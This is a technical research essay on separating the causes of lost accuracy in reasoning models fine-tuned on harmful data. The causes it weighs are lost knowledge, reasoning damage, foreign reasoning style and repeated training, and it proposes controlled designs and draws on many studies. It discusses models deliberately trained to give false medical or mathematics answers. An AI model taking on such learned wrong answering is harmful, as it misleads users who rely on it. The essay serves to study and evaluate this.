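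Opening the reasoning block may not be enough in other models either. *OraclePhys* (2026) describes a model trained to give direct answers to questions about structural mechanics. When asked to reason, it reached the length limit every time without closing the block. Training it on 4,000 short chains of thought fixed this.

An evaluator should record how each reasoning trace ends when the model is forced to reason. If accuracy holds steady under forced reasoning but falls when the model is free to answer directly, the model no longer reasons unless forced to. If accuracy falls in both conditions, brief training on the format of reasoning can show whether the model only needs practice in finishing its traces. Reasoning damage becomes the leading explanation when the traces are complete, the errors are in the steps, and this training does not help.

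### A false fact in sound reasoning

Sound reasoning from a false fact usually gives a wrong answer. In the question about the surgeon, a model may correctly infer that the parathyroid glands have lost their blood supply, then wrongly recall that a branch of the external carotid artery supplies them. It will choose option B without making a logical error.

Lost knowledge can lower scores on reasoning questions more than on recall questions when the reasoning questions need more facts. A model that has lost 10% of the relevant facts at random will fail about 10% of the questions that need one fact, but about 27% of those that need three (1 − 0.9³). An evaluator could easily mistake the larger drop for reasoning damage.

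An early mistake can also cause a model to miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Thapa and colleagues began models' responses with a tentative wrong answer and a remark that more thought was needed. The accuracy of MedReason, a medical reasoning model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. Accuracy generally fell more on reasoning questions than on recall questions, though it fell less for larger general models and those trained by reinforcement learning. Because the researchers supplied a wrong final answer rather than a false fact, the experiment shows only that starting with a wrong answer can impair the reasoning that follows.

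Supplying the facts in the prompt helps separate lost recall from lost reasoning. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses scientific problems with and without a list of the concepts needed to solve them. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) holds the knowledge constant and changes the model, which suits a comparison between a harmful model and its control. If the harmful model matches the control once both have the facts, its reasoning is probably sound. If it still does worse, the result is less clear, since it may be relying on its own false fact instead of the one in the prompt.

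The evaluator can also ask about each fact separately, then compare the models only on problems where both answered all the fact questions correctly. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) similarly pairs a recall question with a multi-step question generated from the same facts about a country, its capital and its continent.

### Four patterns of results

Suppose an evaluator compares a harmful model with its matched control on two tests. The recall test has short factual questions with written answers. The reasoning test has multi-step problems with the necessary facts included, and the evaluator opens the reasoning block. Four results are possible.

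**If only recall falls,** the knowledge may have been overwritten or hidden, and brief retraining can help tell which. Reasoning damage does not fit this result, and format failure is unlikely if both tests ask for answers in the same form. The model may also have learned to answer factual questions wrongly, in which case it may still assign the highest probability to the correct option.

If only reasoning scores fall, lost facts are a poor explanation, since the problems supply the facts. The model may reason badly, fail to finish its reasoning traces, or have learned to give wrong answers to problems of this kind. For models trained on wrong mathematics answers, such as those of Domingues and colleagues, logic puzzles without numbers would help tell general reasoning damage from learned wrong answers, because general damage should lower the puzzle scores too. A false step just before the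 answer in otherwise sound solutions would suggest that the model has learned to answer wrongly.

If scores fall on both the recall and reasoning tests, every explanation remains possible, and several may be true at once. Unreadable answers are the easiest explanation to check. A habit of answering wrongly may also have spread to both tests, or the training may have damaged both knowledge and reasoning. Lost knowledge alone is a weak explanation if the reasoning problems supply the facts needed to solve them, and a strong one otherwise.

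If neither recall nor reasoning scores fell but letter-scored MMLU accuracy did, the model may have started to favor certain letters or begin its replies differently. The MMLU questions may also cover facts that the recall test missed. If MMLU accuracy did not fall either, the model may still have learned to give false answers in ordinary conversation, like the medical model that rarely recommended vaccines.

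## How the quality of training chains of thought affects accuracy

When a reasoning model does worse after training on harmful data, the harmful content is only one possible cause. If the training examples include chains of thought, the model learns from those too. Suppose a developer has another language model write the reasoning behind 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice. The reasoning may be two sentences long where the model being trained would have written two pages. It may skip the step that would reveal the mistake, and it will be in the other model's style. Training on it could make the model reason worse about everything, and training on good advice with the same kind of reasoning might have done as much damage.

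A fine-tuned model's accuracy could depend on whether the content of the training reasoning is correct, whether its steps follow from one another, whether it fits the model's own style, and how often the training repeats it. Most experiments on these properties used harmless data, usually mathematics, because the researchers wanted to improve models' reasoning.

### Wrong answers and disordered steps

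Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared the effects of damaging the content and the structure of training chains of thought. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 solutions to hard mathematics problems, all with correct final answers. The solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long chains of thought in which it often checks its work and changes direction. They trained other copies of Qwen on damaged versions of these solutions, and one on the same number of QwQ solutions with wrong final answers. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with and without AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

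| Training traces | Four tests | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2% | 66.6% |
| Correct and intact | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 74.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 72.6% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 67.0% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% | 61.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% | 56.0% |

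(The paper prints 56.7% as the starting model's average, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Training only on traces with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by 3.2 points compared with training on intact traces, and corrupting 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. Three AIME problems account for most of the 3.2-point drop, which shrinks to 1.0 point when AIME is excluded. Shuffling or replacing the steps did far more harm, with or without AIME. Shuffling removed nearly all the benefit of training, and replacing the steps with ones from other problems left the model about ten points below its accuracy before training.

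The models trained on disordered traces copied the phrasing of reasoning but not its logic. Those trained on fully or partly shuffled steps began more than 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Those trained on steps from other problems sometimes introduced a "Case 2" without a Case 1.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain of thought matters and its content hardly does. The row with all digits replaced shows that this conclusion has a limit. A model can apparently learn despite a lot of wrong arithmetic if some of the numbers are right, but it has nothing to learn from when all of them are wrong.

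Slight disorder in the training traces lowered accuracy only slightly in two studies. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school mathematics, reports that models trained on traces with 10% of the tokens shuffled in some sentences were nearly as accurate as models trained on clean traces, even though none of the reasoning they wrote passed a formal check. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, shuffling a third of the steps lowered accuracy by 4.0 points.

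This experiment taught a model to reason at length, but an evaluator of a harmful reasoning model wants to know how training affects a skill the model already has. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 684 tokens per problem on MATH-500 before training and 3,972 after training on intact traces. The scores therefore mostly show how well the model learned to reason at length from each kind of trace. A model that already reasons well has more skill to lose from training on bad traces, but it may also be better at ignoring them.

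One comparison in the paper comes closer to measuring a loss. After the same model was trained on short solutions from a public dataset, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, it did worse on the other three tests, and its responses became shorter. In the paper's example of a short response, the model derives that a number must be above 1,000 and also at most 100. It then drops the first condition and answers 100, when the correct answer is 901. A long trace would have left room to catch the contradiction and go back. The short solutions contained nothing harmful, so a similar fall after training on terse, harmful reasoning would not be evidence that the harmful content caused it.

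MMLU scores alone would not have shown most of this loss of accuracy. After training on about 7,000 of QwQ's long traces, the model's MMLU score rose from 74.1% to 79.8%, while its score on grade-school mathematics in several languages fell from 42.3% to 30.1%.

### Honest mistakes and invented errors

The wrong solutions in that experiment were honest attempts that failed. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested training on such attempts at a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B try each of 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times and sorted the results into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions. Qwen3-4B generated both sets, so a difference between models trained on them can't come from a difference in which model wrote the solutions.

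On mathematics tests, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. Results were similarly close on MMLU-Pro, where the average over four models trained with the standard loss rose from 36.8% before training to 45.3% with correct solutions and 45.0% with incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions probably came more often from harder problems, which may have made them more useful for training and hidden some of the harm from their errors.

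The models also did better on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on these problems after training on wrong solutions and 23.3 points after training on correct ones, so it had clearly not memorised the wrong answers. One likely reason is that failed attempts at a problem go wrong in different places, so they don't consistently teach the same falsehood. Training on harmful datasets that repeat the same false claim could have a different effect.

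In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error. They trained Gemma-2-2B on solutions that people or the larger Gemma-2-27B had written for competition problems. For one dataset, they prompted the larger model for completely flawed solutions, which contained invented formulas and false lemmas. The starting loss in the table measures how improbable each dataset is under the small model before training, so a lower number means more familiar text.

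| Training solutions | Starting loss | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% |
| Written by people, correct | 0.86 | 17% |
| Written by Gemma, right final answer | 0.57 | 23% |
| Written by Gemma, wrong final answer | 0.58 | 19% |
| Half right, half deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| All deliberately flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

Training on the failed attempts helped the model more than training on correct solutions written by people, but training on the deliberately flawed solutions left it worse than before. The model's starting loss on the deliberately flawed solutions was almost the same as on the good ones, so an unfamiliar style does not explain the damage. The researchers read ten of Gemma's failed attempts and found only minor faults in six, while four of ten solutions with the right answer were fundamentally flawed. Sorting solutions by their final answer therefore separates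 good reasoning from bad only roughly.

Bad medical advice resembles the invented errors more than the failed attempts, because its author made it wrong on purpose. The small effects that Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured are therefore a poor guide to how false reasoning in a harmful dataset would affect accuracy. Chandra and colleagues' results give a better idea of the risk, although they used a small model that could barely solve these problems and reported the best test score from each training run.

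How much errors in the training solutions matter also depends on the task. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% accuracy after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on failed ones. A single wrong operation makes a Countdown solution wrong, whereas a failed attempt at a school problem may still contain a good method.

### Another model's way of reasoning

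The most detailed evidence on style comes from a 2026 study of *off-model training*, in which a student model learns from another model's answers. The researchers used LoRA to train several students on teachers' replies to ordinary chat prompts, then tested each student on 200 questions from each of four tests: MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

Most students kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some scored much lower on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, with larger losses on harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference, so the students had not just copied bad arithmetic. The mathematics tests required long working, whereas MMLU required only a single answer letter. Another model's style is therefore a good explanation for lost accuracy on long problems, but a weak one for a drop in MMLU scores.

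#### Four explanations for the loss

The researchers considered four explanations. One is that the student imitates a weaker teacher and becomes equally weak. Weaker teachers tended to do more damage, but much of that pattern came from the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics. Qwen students also lost accuracy after training on output from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models than the students.

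The improbability of a teacher's answers predicted the damage only weakly, which is evidence against another explanation, that improbable text forces large, erratic changes to the weights. For example, lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher were more improbable than its chat replies but did much less harm.

The training might also act like random noise in the weights, which should impair the student everywhere. To test this, the researchers labelled half the training examples "mode A" and paired them with the student's own answers. They labelled the other half "mode B" and paired them with the teacher's answers. The trained student solved problems about as well as before when its prompt included the mode A label, but did worse with the mode B label. The same weights produced both results, so the training can't have damaged the student's ability to reason in general. This is the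 strongest evidence in the study, and it counts against any explanation in which a capability is gone from the weights.

The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a way of reasoning it has little practice in. Qwen models, for instance, set out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, and they stopped doing so after training on Llama-8B's replies. Several results fit this explanation:

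- Brief training on chat replies that the student had written before the off-model training usually restored most of its accuracy, although the replies had nothing to do with the tests.
- Starting a damaged Qwen model's response with a piece of its original text helped it much more than the same text helped Llama models.
- Two Qwen3 reasoning models lost less when the researchers trained only their answers and switched reasoning back on for the test.

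The quick recovery is weak evidence that style caused the loss of accuracy. Training a model on its old answers moves it back toward its earlier behavior in every respect, so accuracy should return whether the fault was style or something else. A useful control would be to retrain another copy on an equal amount of good text written by a third model. If only the student's own text restored accuracy, style would be a much more convincing cause.

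"Style" also has to mean more than tone of voice. Training models on replies they had written themselves in the manner of a pirate did little or no damage except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. The replies sounded unusual, but the same model had chosen what to say and in what order. The choice and order of steps are probably what is hard for a student model to learn from another model.

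#### Exceptions and limits

With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the study can detect large losses but not small ones. All its recovery tests used students trained on one weak teacher, Llama-8B. The damage sometimes went beyond habit. The researchers gave a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap between this model and the undamaged one narrowed with more attempts but did not close.

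Llama-70B was the main exception. When the researchers trained all of its weights instead of using LoRA, it lost accuracy in both modes, and its own text did not fully restore that accuracy, while the Qwen students recovered completely. The researchers suggest that Llama-70B could not easily tell its own text from Llama-8B's. That might explain why accuracy fell in both modes, but not why this happened with full training and not with LoRA.

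Other work also mostly finds that a model's own reasoning is better training data than reasoning from another source. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports markedly better results from training on a model's own traces than on those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. *Weasel* (2026), which trains models to use websites, found that training on another author's reasoning could make a model less accurate than it was before training. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on answers without reasoning cut a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, partly because the model stopped reasoning at length. Accuracy reached 43.7% when the teacher was a copy of the same model that had been shown the example answers.

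Not all the findings agree. Sheikh trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on traces by gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model from another company, and its forced accuracy on competition problems stayed at 95% or slightly above. This was a mild test, because the model had moved only a little toward gpt-oss's traces, but similar traces lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also reports that closeness between teacher and student does not explain why traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss generalise differently. It looks for the cause in reasoning patterns instead, which may amount to saying that structure and style are hard to separate.

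### Repeated solutions

Repeating training solutions can do harm that no test detects until later. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions, so content and style were both as good as the model could make them. Of the two copies used to compare free and forced accuracy, one saw 579 solutions about eight times each and the other saw 4,480 once each. A third copy saw the 579 problems just as often but got a new solution each time. Sheikh then trained all three further on data unrelated to mathematics. The table gives forced accuracy on 221 problems from MATH-500.

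| Reasoning training | Before further training | One epoch of everyday instructions | Twenty faster updates on instructions | Twenty faster updates on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

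Before the further training, the models were equally accurate, at about 95%. After an epoch of everyday instructions, accuracy was 86.0% for the model trained on repeated solutions and 94.8% for the one that saw each solution once. The copy trained on new solutions lost no accuracy, so the repeated text caused the drop, not the small number of problems. With gpt-oss's traces, the harsher instruction stage reduced the accuracy of the model trained on repeated traces to 33.7%.

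Most of this loss was easy to reverse. The instruction stage had left one model at 59.3%, and five updates on correct solutions to new problems closed 98% of its gap to the model that had seen each solution once. The model at 22.5% recovered about as far. Sheikh measured recovery only after these harsher stages, but the milder loss at 86.0% is presumably no harder to reverse.

#### Why repetition might make a model fragile

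One training update changes LoRA's product BA by approximately

Δ(BA) ≈ ΔB · A + B · ΔA

so the larger B already is, the more a given change in A moves the weights. Repetition roughly doubled the size of the B matrices compared with single exposure. Five updates of the harsher instruction training then moved the weights 2.4 times as far in the model with repeated solutions.

If this is right, merging BA into the main weights and starting a new adapter, with B reset to zero, should protect the model. It did so through the epoch of everyday instructions, after which accuracy was 96.2%. But after the harsher instruction stage, the model trained on repeated solutions still lost 9.4 points more than the one trained on each solution once. Large B matrices can therefore be only part of the cause, and Sheikh presents them as an explanation that fits the measurements, not as a proven mechanism.

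The size of the effect is hard to predict. In repeats of the experiment with other problems and seeds, the extra loss after the harsher instruction stage ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. The effect also grew with the number of training passes. The 9B model lost at most about three points after one or three passes and 9.5 after five. Two other models broke down after only three passes in one of the harsher stages.

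#### What this means for harmful datasets

A small harmful dataset may need many passes, while a larger control dataset needs only one. The two models could then score equally at first but differ after any further training, for reasons unrelated to the harmful content. Both models should see each text the same number of times.

Testing for hidden knowledge involves briefly retraining the model. If the retraining data consist of bare exam answers, they resemble the data that left Sheikh's model at 22.5% accuracy. A harmful model that had already been trained on its data eight times could lose accuracy during such a test, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that its knowledge was gone. Starting a new adapter and including chains of thought in the retraining data should make this less likely.

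### A two-by-two design

An evaluator can separate the effect of false content from the effect of reasoning written by another model by training four copies of the starting model on the same prompts. Two copies train on true answers and two on false ones. In each pair, one copy trains on the starting model's own reasoning and the other on another model's.

The final answers have to be identical within each pair, or differences between the answers will affect the comparison of authors. *TraceForge* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, which keep a teacher's answer fixed and vary the style of the reasoning, and warns against treating a model trained on different answers as a test of style. *Weasel* shows a practical way to keep answers fixed by giving the model the required action and asking it to write plausible reasoning that leads there. The evaluator should use this method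 for all four datasets, including the true ones, because reasoning written to reach a known answer may differ from reasoning written without knowing the answer.

False reasoning also needs a sound structure, or the false datasets will differ from the true ones in structure as well as accuracy. The instructions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used for mathematics are a good model. They require exactly one wrong step, and every later step must use the wrong result as if it were right. The true and false datasets should also match in length and number of training passes.

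Even then, false reasoning by the starting model may not be typical of it, because the model would rarely write such text without the instruction. The starting loss can be used to check this. If it is much higher for the false datasets than for the true ones by the same author, the design has not fully separated falsity from unfamiliarity. In Chandra and colleagues' data, the starting loss was nearly the same for Gemma's flawed and correct solutions, so false text can be familiar.

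#### Reading the result

Suppose the starting model solves 90% of a set of long problems, and the four trained copies score as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Own reasoning | Foreign reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 89% | 78% |
| False answers | 86% | 76% |

The effect of each property is the average of two differences:

falsity = ½[(89 − 86) + (78 − 76)] = 2.5 points

foreign reasoning = ½[(89 − 78) + (86 − 76)] = 10.5 points

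Fine-tuning itself accounts for the remaining point, from 90% to 89%. A researcher who compared only the starting model and the copy trained on false answers with foreign reasoning would see a fall of 14 points and could easily blame all of it on the false answers. A researcher whose control was trained on the starting model's own correct answers could make the same mistake, since that comparison shows a difference of 13 points. A matched control with the same foreign author shows a difference of 2 points, which is close to the actual effect of the false answers but doesn't identify the main cause of the fall.

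The possible explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | True, own | False, own | True, foreign | False, foreign | Where the loss is clearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning as such | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Depends on the training |
| Overwritten knowledge | Holds | Falls | Holds | Falls | Recall of the contradicted facts |
| Hidden knowledge | May fall a little | Falls | May fall a little | Falls | Recall, until brief retraining |
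| Learned wrong answering | Holds | Falls | Holds | Falls | Written answers, more than option probabilities |
| Reasoning damage from false steps | Holds | Falls | Holds | Falls | Long problems with the facts supplied |
| Unfamiliar reasoning style | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls | Long problems, while letter-scored MMLU holds |
| Format failure from the foreign format | Holds | Holds | Falls | Falls | Unreadable answers |

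Four of the explanations predict that mainly the copies trained on false answers will lose accuracy. The design cannot distinguish between these four, so the tests of recall, option probabilities and recovery are still needed. It can show whether those tests target the right kind of cause. If the copy trained on true answers with foreign reasoning has lost as much accuracy as the harmful model, overwritten facts are unlikely to explain the loss.

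This design holds the structure of the reasoning and the repetition of examples constant, so testing each requires a separate copy of the model. One copy could be trained on true answers with the starting model's own reasoning in shuffled order, and the other on a tenth of the examples, shown ten times as often. The second copy should get some harmless further training before the test, since Sheikh's models looked equal without it.

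With n runs of each copy and a standard deviation of σ between runs, training noise gives each of the two effects a standard error of σ/√n. If σ is the 4.4 points measured in the Greek reasoning experiment, five runs of each copy, or twenty in all, would reduce the standard error to about 2 points. It is much harder to establish whether false reasoning does more harm when it is also foreign, because the standard error of that comparison is 2σ/√n. The same precision would take about twenty runs of each copy.

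### What studies of harmful training have covered

A non-exhaustive search in early December 2026 found no study that trained a reasoning model on harmful chains of thought and reported the model's capability with controls of this kind, though one may exist.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues come closest to testing how the quality of training chains of thought affects accuracy. They had Qwen3.6-27B write both the wrong answers and the correct control answers, so the model trained on its own text in both cases. The instructions for right and wrong mathematics answers had the same rules on length and tone. MMLU accuracy mostly held, so false answers in a familiar style did little damage to what that test measures. But the training answers contained at most a few lines of working, not long chains of thought. The researchers also report only MMLU and IFEval as tests of capability, the two tests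 that changed least in the off-model study, so they could have missed a loss on long problems. They suggest repeating the work with models that reason.

Domingues and colleagues probably cover the other two combinations, since GPT-4o wrote the answers in several of their datasets and they trained only open models. Their controls lost no capability on average, so training on another model's answers was fairly harmless by itself in that benchmark, at least after one pass at a low learning rate. But only one of the benchmark's three tests, GSM8K, requires much calculation. The paper lists reasoning traces as a possible addition to future versions.

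The two studies can't replace the full design because they use different models, data and tests. Subtracting a score in one study from a score in the other would mix the effects of those differences with the effects of falsity and authorship.

An evaluator who can't train four copies could still learn a lot by training one more. The starting model can rewrite the harmful dataset's reasoning in its own words, keeping the same false answers, and the new copy can train on the result. When Chandra and colleagues had Gemma paraphrase correct solutions written by people, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for the 2B model and from 30% to 37% for a 9B model. If the original harmful data lowered accuracy but the rewritten data do not, the false answers were not enough to cause the loss. A rewrite may also fill in missing steps, so this comparison would not show whether the problem was unfamiliar wording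 or careless reasoning.
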